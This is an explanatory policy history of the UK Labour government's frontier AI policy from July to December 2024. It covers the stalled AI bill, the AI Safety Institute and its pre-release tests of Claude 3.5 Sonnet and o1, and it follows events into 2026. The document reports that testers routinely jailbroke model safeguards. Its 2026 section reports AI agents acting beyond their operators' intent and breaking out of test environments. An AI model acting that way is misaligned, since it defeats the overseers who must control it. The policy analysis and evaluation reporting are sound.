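# The new Labour government's AI policy, July to December 2024

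## What Labour inherited and what it had promised

The Labour Party under Keir Starmer won the United Kingdom's general election on 4 July 2024, ending fourteen years of Conservative rule. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Britain had no such rules. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had left AI to existing regulators, relied on voluntary pledges from the frontier companies, and set up a government body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), to test their models. In its first six months, the new government commissioned a plan for AI-led economic growth and shelved £1.3 billion of publicly funded computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. It did not publish a bill on frontier AI or a consultation on one.

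### The Conservative approach

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in 2023, was responsible for AI. In March of that year it issued a white paper proposing five principles for AI: safety and robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability, and a means of contesting decisions and seeking redress. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, and there would be no separate AI regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, revised its data protection guidance to deal with fairness in AI systems. The government reasoned that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on where and how people use it, and that a regulator that knows the sector can judge this better than a new body could.

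The principles had no legal force. Ministers had said in the white paper that they expected to require regulators to have regard to them, when Parliament had time, but by the end of 2023 they no longer planned to do so in the near future. Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, gave the reasons on 13 December in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She said that a law took about a year to pass, that the next generation of models would arrive within six months, and that no country yet understood the risks well enough to legislate properly. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked what harm a one-clause bill could do, she replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone. But she told the committee more than once that every country would eventually have to pass an AI law.

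Eight weeks later, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the department's reply to the white paper consultation, explained what such a law might look like. It kept the sector-by-sector scheme for the large majority of AI systems but gave reasons why the scheme might fail for the most capable general-purpose models. These models have so many uses that no single regulator's remit covers them, and one flaw can cause harm in several sectors at once. Existing law also tends to place liability on the wrong party. DSIT imagined an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which a British supplier has built on a foreign company's model. The model's training data carried a historic bias, and the tool rejects a well-qualified candidate. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is the party least able to find or fix the fault.

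DSIT concluded from this that all countries would "in time" want mandatory rules for the developers of such models. The rules it sketched would cover only developers above a threshold, which officials would set by combining the computing power used in training with a model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks and meet corporate governance requirements. The government would act only if it was not confident that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and it could write rules that did not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

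Those conditions were demanding, and ministers attached no date to them. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a law firm's briefing for clients, understandably reduced the whole response to the news that there would be no new AI legislation. The Conservatives and Labour both expected to bind the same handful of developers by law eventually, but they differed over timing and over whether the voluntary system had to fail first. Another firm's briefing, Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the UK's digital regulation landscape*, overstated the contrast by moving from the Conservative framework to Labour's pledge with the word "Conversely".

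Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, made use of the overlap. On 21 February 2024, he told Donelan that the government's own paper foresaw mandatory reporting for frontier AI in every jurisdiction, and asked why the minister was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). This slightly overstated the paper, in which DSIT had mentioned reporting requirements only as something the United States was exploring, but the political point was fair. DSIT had also promised an update on new responsibilities for frontier AI developers by the end of 2024, so a re-elected Conservative government would have been due to set out its position at about the same time as Labour was.

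### What the companies had pledged

Kyle called the existing arrangements the "voluntary code", but there was no single code. The phrase covered pledges from two international summits. The pledges differ on what a government may see of a model and when, the issue that later became contentious.

Sunak hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its second day, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, met the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. The UK government published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement rather than a signed agreement. It said that participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Models should be tested before and after release, and each government would ensure that outside evaluators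 examined the models developed in its own country. No company committed in the statement to hand over a particular model, to do so by a given stage, or to wait for the results.

British ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. Donelan told the Commons committee that the companies had signed up "to allow for pre-deployment testing" (examination by outsiders before release). DSIT wrote in February 2024 that leading companies had pledged to give AISI "priority access to their systems". The published statement does not contain these assurances, though the companies may have given them in private.

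At the following summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a longer and more exact list of promises. They included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as most of the Bletchley group. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and set out what it would do if a model reached or passed one. If no safeguard could reduce the risk enough, the company would not develop or release the model.

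The Seoul commitments were much firmer than the Bletchley statement on the conduct of companies, but weaker on access for governments. Companies would take account of outside evaluations, including those by governments, "as appropriate". They would explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by saying that none did. They would also share information too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", again as appropriate. These included a company's home government, defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the sixteen signatories had its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory was Google), so the clause gave the British government no particular claim to this information.

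The wording also left companies to decide how much to tell anyone before they trained a model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, asked what a company should publish before training begins and what it should give only to trusted actors. Researchers were still working on that question eight months after the summit, which suggests that a minister would have a lot to decide before turning the pledges into law.

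### The AI Safety Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023, and was Britain's contribution to the Bletchley testing plan. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had led the taskforce without pay, stayed on. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its jobs were to evaluate advanced models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

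The evaluations were to cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help criminals or terrorists, for example in cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to privacy;
- the strength of a model's safeguards against misuse;
- signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself.

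DSIT argued that the government should test AI models even though companies already tested their own, because nobody outside a company could verify its results and because tests bearing on national security need secret knowledge that only a state has.

AISI was not a regulator. It would never certify a model as safe, because DSIT doubted that any available test could show this, and it would have no power over whether a company released a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. It was also part of DSIT, and Parliament had passed no Act to create it, so a minister could change its purpose or close it without asking Parliament. Labour spoke of changing this by giving AISI a "statutory footing", meaning that its existence and duties would be set down in law.

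### Labour's promises in opposition

Labour announced the first version of its pledge on the day the Bletchley summit ended, in reply to Sunak's remark that he would not "rush" to regulate. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), companies would have to report to the government before training any model above a certain capability level, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

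Kyle repeated this in February 2024. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported him saying that legislators had been "behind the curve" on social media and that Labour would not let this happen with AI. "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", Kyle promised, under which developers would "have to release all of the test data". Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* shows that Labour had kept the duties from the previous November, which were advance notice of powerful models and independent oversight of the tests. The plan went well beyond anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley.

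By the summer Labour's tone had changed. Kyle told founders and investors at London Tech Week on 12 June that Labour would keep AISI, give it a basis in law, and pass legislation obliging the frontier labs to "release their safety data". But according to *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024), Kyle also reassured them: "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code". The law would preserve the standards that companies already accepted and require new entrants to meet them too. Kyle does not seem to have mentioned advance notice or independent oversight this time, and did not say whether the labs would have to release the data to officials or to the public.

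A law that only made the existing pledges compulsory would not have required anyone to hand over safety data, because neither summit had produced an unconditional promise to do so. In the June version, Kyle was therefore describing a modest law and a more ambitious one as though they were the same.

The manifesto, which Labour launched the next day, settled none of this. In the chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, the party promised to make sure that AI models were developed and used safely, by imposing "binding regulation" on the "handful of companies" behind the most powerful ones and banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The whole pledge was one sentence, in which Labour did not name the companies, say what the regulation would require of them, give a date, or mention AISI or test data.

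The pledge appears in the manifesto's chapter on growth, directly after a promise of a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators speed up approvals, and shortly after promises to support the AI sector and remove planning obstacles to data centres. Observers inferred the missing details from Kyle's speeches. On the morning after the election, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, predicted that the law would look like a formal version of the voluntary commitments.

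### New ministers and a larger department

Starmer appointed Kyle Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology on 5 July, as CaSE's *Ministerial appointments in Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) recorded. Patrick Vallance, who had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic, became science minister. He was not a member of Parliament and received a peerage in order to serve, as Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance made science minister as Starmer calls in external experts* explained. Feryal Clark, the MP for Enfield North, became Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government, a post in the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks. *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024), from CITMA, the professional body for trade mark attorneys, noted that her brief included intellectual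 property and was substantially wider than her Conservative predecessor's.

On 8 July DSIT announced that it would take in the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the public sector. All three came from the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the work of government. The enlarged DSIT was to be the "digital centre of government". It would help other departments use technology in health, policing, energy and education, and make it easier for public bodies to share data.

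Kyle described the change to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November as one of his first actions in office (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He said the department was also "shifting its focus" towards economic growth. The ministry that was supposed to write binding rules for AI companies had thus also become the part of government most responsible for getting AI into public services and attracting investment in it. The two tasks can coexist, but they compete for the time of the same ministers and officials. Kyle's opening statement to the Lords focused on public services, data centres and the coming AI action plan, and did not mention frontier regulation.

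The arrangement lasted two years. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, abolished DSIT and divided its work. Science went to an enlarged business department, the Government Digital Service to the culture department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister. The UK government's *Ministerial appointments July 2026* (2026) already names ministers in the successor departments. Writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. Dunlop argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its earlier reorganisation, and that its great merit had been to keep AI policy and digital government in one department.

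### How a pledge becomes law

A manifesto pledge has no legal effect. A new government first announces its planned laws in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out at the opening of a session of Parliament. The speech does not bind ministers, who may drop a bill it mentions or introduce one it leaves out. For a technical subject, the department usually publishes a consultation next, giving companies, researchers and the public some weeks or months to comment on its proposals. Officials then draft a bill. The House of Commons and the House of Lords each debate its principles, examine it clause by clause and vote on amendments, and they must agree on a single text before the King's assent turns it into an Act. The Act often leaves detailed duties to later regulations.

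Donelan's estimate of a year for all this was an average, and Labour's large Commons majority meant it could move faster if it wanted to. By convention, the Lords also do not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, so Parliament was unlikely to be the obstacle. The government had still not decided what the bill should contain, and its first occasion to announce a decision was the King's Speech of 17 July.

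## Whether to require testing of the most powerful models by law

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 contained one sentence on frontier AI, at the end of a paragraph about employment rights. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" those developing the most powerful models, according to the official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024). That text names a bill in square brackets after most of the government's legislative promises, but not after this one.

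*The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), the briefing notes that accompanied the speech, does not list an AI bill either. The Institute for Government counted 40 bills in the speech and notes, the most since 2005. Four were draft bills, which a government uses to show Parliament a law it has not finished, so ministers could have listed an unfinished AI bill in that form. Euronews (2024) described widespread predictions of a bill resembling the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across the whole economy.

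Kyle gave more detail on 26 July in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The statement was mainly about the plan for growth, but it included several paragraphs on legislation. The law would apply to "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models", create no new rules for people using AI, and deal with "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". It would also put AISI on a statutory footing. Kyle asked for the growth plan by September and promised to launch a consultation on the law "shortly", without setting a date.

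Kyle and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, met Google, Microsoft and Apple at the end of July, according to a Financial Times report of 1 August cited in Iptegrity's *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*. Computing reported that Kyle had assured companies they would not face a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds an extra provision. The planned bill would make the existing voluntary agreements binding and change the status of AISI. TipRanks, summarising the same Financial Times report, said the bill would come later that year.

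Even after this, lawyers were unsure what the bill would cover. *The UK's new AI Bill*, a note by the law firm RPC, predicted that the bill would set principles for any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, the opposite of what Kyle had told Parliament.

### Ministers disagree about testing

Kyle gave his firmest account of the bill to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November, saying it would turn the voluntary code into law and so create "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing". This went further than his position in February, when, according to NBC Chicago, he told the BBC that Labour would "compel by law" the release of test results to the government. Access to the models would let officials choose the tests themselves instead of relying on results from tests the companies had chosen.

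Kyle presented the new duty as a result of making the existing pledges binding, although neither summit text contained it. The day after he gave this answer, he told a Financial Times summit on AI that the government would legislate within a year. He later supplied five notes correcting or qualifying the transcript, on matters such as budget figures and a government chatbot, but none concerned this answer.

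On 21 November, Vallance answered for the government in a Lords debate on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. His speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). He repeated the promise of binding requirements, said they would build on the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, and announced an "extensive consultation". Asked about mandatory safety testing, he said that the existing model, "which has been a voluntary one", was "the correct one" and had made big companies want to come to the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

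Vallance's two promises are compatible because most of the Seoul pledges concern a company's own conduct. Parliament could make those pledges compulsory and leave access to models to be negotiated. But such a law would not include the compulsion that Kyle had announced sixteen days earlier.

Kyle did not use the word again when he appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December. He stressed how little would change, saying "I am not changing the voluntary code itself". He later asked for a clarification to the transcript. Note 5 replaces "the voluntary code", which he had said set the regulatory level, with "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits".

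The clarification matters because the summit commitments are public and do not include compulsory testing. Kyle had been able to attribute compulsory testing to "the voluntary code" because nobody could look that code up. Taken literally, the corrected answer put him closer to Vallance's position than to his own evidence of four weeks earlier, but no MP asked him about the difference.

He also told the committee that testing by AISI made sure "all the issues you can imagine are taken care of" before release. DSIT had made much weaker claims about testing when it founded the institute.

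### The case for each course

Kyle's best argument for a narrow law was about who should be responsible for the decision. He told MPs that none of them could go on television and justify leaving so powerful a technology to a code among the companies themselves. A company can drop a voluntary pledge whenever it wants. It might do so under new owners, or when racing a competitor that never signed, which is when outside testing would be most useful. Companies that already keep their promises would lose little under a law and would gain some protection from less careful rivals. The weakness is that the pledges contain qualifying phrases that would let a company obey the law while showing officials nothing.

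The case for keeping testing voluntary rested on what AISI had achieved without legal powers. Vallance told the Lords that it had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, before and after release. That same week it had published a detailed report on its pre-release testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers may be able to ask a willing company for things that no statute lists, whereas a company under compulsion has reason to supply only the legal minimum. The science of testing was also young, so a test written into law in 2024 might well have dated quickly. The Conservatives had warned in February that binding measures introduced too soon could "quickly become out of date".

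But in May 2024, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. Vallance's list of cooperative companies does not answer that complaint, because a list that leaves out refusals would make any voluntary system look good.

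Others thought Kyle's bill would cover too little. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, welcomed the King's Speech but said it should be only a first step, according to Tech Monitor. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wanted a central AI authority, and his private member's bill to create one had passed the Lords before the election stopped it. Both reasoned that AI mostly affects people through an employer, a public service or the police, which Kyle's bill would not have covered.

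The Joint Committee on Human Rights later made this argument with evidence in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It heard that some AI systems profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and that others flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Many regulators dealt with parts of the problem, but none coordinated the work, and large developers could pass liability on to the organisations that used their systems. DSIT had described much the same fault in February 2024. Kyle had replied, in effect, that a law that tried to name every use of AI would get "bogged down".

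Writers, musicians and publishers had a separate reason to want a wider law. AI companies had trained models on copyright works without asking, and rights holders wanted control over this use, payment for it and information about which works had been taken. A Lords committee supported them in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the report that Vallance was answering in November. The committee told the government that it could not "sit on its hands for the next decade" and wait for the courts. A bill aimed at the developers of the largest models was an obvious place to settle the matter, since it would cover many of the same companies.

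### What the bill would have had to define

Kyle described the bill as small and said it would change little. To draft it, ministers would still have had to settle at least three questions that the summit texts had left open.

The government would have had to specify which developers the law covered. Kyle told the Lords committee that "all the frontier AI labs based in America" and DeepMind had signed the code, but firms from other countries had signed at Seoul too. A list of names would go out of date, and a threshold of the kind DSIT had sketched would need regular revision. The promise to regulate only "the AI systems of tomorrow" made setting a threshold harder, because it implied one above every model then on sale, which officials would have had to choose before any model had crossed it.

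Nearly all the companies were also foreign. Parliament can impose duties on companies that offer a model in Britain, but a company can respond by not offering it there. Models with open weights, which anybody can download and run, are even harder to regulate, because a release in any country is in practice a release in Britain.

"Access" could mean letting testers send questions to a finished model, or also giving them a version without its safeguards, the weights, or records of how it was trained. Testers would find less in a few days than in two months, and a developer could keep changing the model after they had finished. Kyle said that companies would submit models to "the relevant safety institute", but the United States had its own institute. If that was the relevant one for an American company, the British law might have given AISI no new access.

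The hardest decision was what should happen when a model tested badly. AISI did not pass or fail models, so Parliament would have had to create a standard for AISI or another body to apply. Companies had promised at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous, but each company set its own threshold and judged whether a model had reached it. To make that promise enforceable, an official, a minister or a court would need the power to overrule the company. On 5 November Lord Strasburger asked Kyle whether AISI would "have teeth to step in". Kyle talked about the institute's statutory footing, the work of other regulators and the need for international cooperation, but did not say whether anybody would be able to stop a release.

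The choice between Kyle's two versions of the bill mattered a great deal. If companies kept control of all three matters, the law would be easy to write but add little. State control would give Britain a licensing system or something close to it, and Kyle could no longer have told the industry that he was not disrupting anything.

### Why no bill appeared

Ministers did not explain the delay in any of their statements from July to December 2024. Some of the possible explanations have better evidence than others.

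The bill may have been hard to draft, but this is an inference. Iptegrity raised the possibility in 2024, pointing to overlaps with planned laws on data, product safety and cybersecurity, and the problems above make it plausible. But officials had already begun work on rules for the most powerful models by April 2024, under Sunak, according to The Star's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024). Difficulty in drafting can explain why there was no bill by December, but not why there was no consultation, since departments use consultations to get help with difficult definitions.

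The copyright dispute is well documented, but there is little record of how it affected the bill in 2024. At Labour's conference in September, Feryal Clark said that she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" on the use of copyright works in training, and suggested a consultation as early as October. Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that she then corrected herself, saying that the government was holding round tables between AI companies and the creative industries and might amend existing law or write a new one. On 21 November Vallance promised a formal consultation on copyright "shortly", the same word used four months earlier to promise the frontier AI consultation. Ministers launched the copyright consultation on 17 December, but the frontier AI consultation had still not appeared.

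Copyright gave ministers a reason to fear their own AI bill. On 3 December Kyle complained to MPs that peers had tabled 230 amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a measure on data sharing and digital identity. The two Houses then fought over AI and copyright in that bill until June 2025, when it passed with very few provisions on the subject, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Any AI bill would have attracted the same amendments. It is reasonable to infer that ministers foresaw this, but there seems to be no record of them saying so in 2024.

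Press reports support the explanation that US policy caused the delay. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources in early 2025 for a postponement until at least the summer, and reported that ministers were reconsidering because of the deregulatory approach in the United States. Donald Trump won the presidency on 5 November, the same day Kyle promised the Lords committee that submitting models would be compulsory. The timing fits the milder language that followed, but it cannot explain the delay from July to October, when ministers had already taken three months over what they had said would happen "shortly".

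The last explanation, that the government gave priority to growth, is partly documented and partly reported. Ministers said that DSIT was now an economic department. Kyle and Vallance both boasted of the £24.3 billion of AI investment that companies had pledged at a government summit in October, and City AM reported a reluctance to discourage such investment, particularly from American firms. No document shows that a minister gave up the bill in exchange for investment. But only this explanation, of the four, covers the whole period, from the King's Speech, which did not include the bill, to December, when there was still no consultation. Probably the bill was already a low priority, and the American election made it unwelcome.

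### What became of the bill

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill was at least another year away, because Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, which he had repeatedly promised in 2024 not to write. Liz Kendall replaced him that September, and in early December she all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The King's Speech of 2026 did not include one, and that September the Guardian reported that the later plans had also lapsed.

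By then the subject had become more urgent. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported cases over the summer. The government still rejected a legal power to switch off dangerous models. It argued that blocking a system in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which drew on a BBC report. But a spokesperson conceded that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found the government still struggling to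 agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
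4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

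Kyle's bill, as he described it to the Lords, would have filled the second gap and perhaps part of the third. He had not addressed the first or seventh. The fourth shows how the problem had changed since 2024, when ministers spoke of testing before "release". Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents had broken out of test environments, and a duty that starts shortly before release may come too late to prevent such escapes. On the older dispute, the committee agreed with the position Kyle took on 5 November rather than with Vallance. It praised AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither access to new models before release nor any action when the state and a company disagreed about safety.

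Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, answered MPs on 30 November with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, reproduced them in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and did not announce a bill. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a blunter reason for not having one. He said a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that regulating them was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

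## What the AI Safety Institute should be

Besides making the summit pledges compulsory, Kyle's bill would have moved the AI Safety Institute (AISI) out of DSIT and made it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In his evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, published as *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), Kyle credited Rishi Sunak with founding AISI and said that its safety work was keeping up with the frontier companies. But the bill was never introduced, so AISI remained part of DSIT, with no legal power to require access to a model.

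### AISI's work in the period

In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote that it had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024. Some of these models were already public, and Ilott and Leung did not say how many AISI had evaluated before release.

AISI's staff put hundreds of automated questions to a model to assess its abilities quickly, and had specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with it. They also ran trials to test whether novices or students did better at a potentially harmful task with AI's help. AISI kept some results secret because they were sensitive.

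The AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and had just announced an office in San Francisco. That month the Commons science committee praised the "impressive and growing" team, as Research Professional News reported, and asked the next government to let it keep recruiting. The team kept growing, and DSIT counted over 100 technical staff in its accounts for 2025–26.

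In October AISI opened a grant scheme for research on the risks of using AI in particular sectors, such as healthcare and energy. According to DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the scheme had £4 million for about 20 projects, out of an £8.5 million fund that the Conservatives had announced in May. Kyle presented the scheme as a way to build public trust and so speed up the adoption of AI. AISI planned to award the first grants in February 2025.

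### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI published two detailed reports in these months on models it had tested before their release, both with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first concerned Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarised the results on 19 November. The two institutes had tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each ran its own tests, and they gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

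In AISI's cyber tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools in a closed virtual environment. After receiving a short instruction, it proposed a command, which the testers' software ran before returning the output. This cycle repeated until the model found a hidden piece of text or ran out of steps. It had ten attempts at each of 47 tasks and passed a task if any attempt succeeded. Experts had graded the tasks by the skill they required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" had one to three years of professional security experience. AISI had 32 of the tasks developed privately, which made the answers less likely to be in the model's training data.

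The upgraded Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks (36%), one more than its predecessor (29%). When the model failed, testers sometimes gave it help to find out how much it needed. In one case they supplied the method of attack and an outline of the code, and it still could not write a working program.

AISI did not publish its findings on biology. The American testers found that the model scored well below human experts on most sets of questions, but with specialist software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI found that testers could "routinely" get round Anthropic's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. NIST added that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers might have further defences.

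US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers of the technical report not to take its results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested it for a limited time and in a few areas, and they expected users to find better ways of bypassing its safeguards.

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covered the same areas except safeguards. The model performed much like its rivals overall, but in the American cyber tests it solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The table shows the share of tasks each of the two models solved in AISI's own tests.

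| AISI's tests | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model (November) | o1 | Best comparison model (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These numbers are rough. The upgraded Sonnet, which has the 46% in the second row, had scored 36% at the same level a month earlier. That change is larger than the gap between Sonnet and its predecessor in November. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave two different apprentice scores in the same technical report, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using software tools, and AISI said it had too little time to judge the upper limit of its abilities.

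The tests nevertheless gave the British government information about two leading models before the public could use them. It is less clear how deeply AISI could examine such models. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the June version of that model, argued that AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access", while Google DeepMind had let outside testers weaken its model's safety settings. The post inferred the shallow access from what Anthropic had not said. Companies also decided how to present the results. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the institutes' tests but left out what they had found.

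### The San Francisco meeting

On 20 and 21 November AISI attended the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the meeting (2024), they agreed to work together on research and testing methods and to develop a common approach to assessing risk. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes, but NIST did not list Britain among the contributors.

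Before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when working from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is also a reason for caution about the Sonnet and o1 scores. Anybody could already download Llama, so the exercise did not show whether the network could obtain a new model from a reluctant company. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the meeting "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", but neither the American nor the British institute could have stopped a company from releasing one.

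### Independence from ministers

Kyle wanted to protect AISI from politicians. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November that the change would give it "a bit of independence and a long-term future". In December he told MPs that its objectives would be set in statute and that no minister, "including me", would be able to interfere with it. Companies and the public could then see that Britain's capacity to test AI did not depend on who was in office.

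Kyle did not mention one good reason to make AISI more independent of ministers. DSIT was trying to attract investment from some of the companies whose models AISI tested, and a minister in that position might prefer not to publicise a bad result. Still, a new legal status would have given only partial protection, since ministers would still have funded the institute. Kyle was also combining two separate reforms, giving AISI legal duties and moving it out of the department. Parliament can give legal duties to a unit inside a ministry, and ministers can set up some kinds of arm's-length body without an Act, so he could have given AISI more distance from himself while the bill was delayed.

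The case for leaving AISI inside government has to be pieced together from accounts of how it worked, because moving it out was official policy. Ilott and Leung called it a "cutting-edge start-up in government", which combined the speed of a technology company with the authority of the state. A unit inside a ministry may also find it easier to get the secret information that national security tests require. Ministers could use its expertise directly. Asked about bias in a new government chatbot, Kyle told the Lords that AISI was among the resources DSIT had for designing its own AI systems safely. And companies had little to fear from showing a model to a body that could not punish them, which was close to Vallance's reason for keeping testing voluntary.

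Ilott and Leung welcomed the proposed law as a "critical step" towards the power and independence AISI needed. As officials, they were unlikely to oppose their minister's policy in public, but their reference to "power" went further than Kyle's talk of protecting AISI from politics. It raised the question of whether AISI was independent of the companies.

### Whether testing models can make AI safe

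The Ada Lovelace Institute had put that question seven weeks before the election. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), its researchers spoke to dozens of people who worked on AI testing or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. They concluded that tests of models could reveal useful things about capabilities but could not show that an AI product was safe, for three reasons:

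- A company can train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests that suit it.
- Small changes after a test can alter a model's behaviour, so the version that testers approve may differ from the one the public gets.
- Safety depends on who uses a product and where, and a laboratory test of the underlying model leaves this out.

The researchers thought voluntary access made matters worse. They cited reports that three of the four main developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested. Even willing companies usually let testers send prompts to a model but not inspect its training data. The researchers compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and no regulator could refuse approval. They wanted AISI to work with sector regulators, and Parliament to give both the power to demand access and block a release. They warned that effective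 safety regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year, which a levy on the industry might have to cover.

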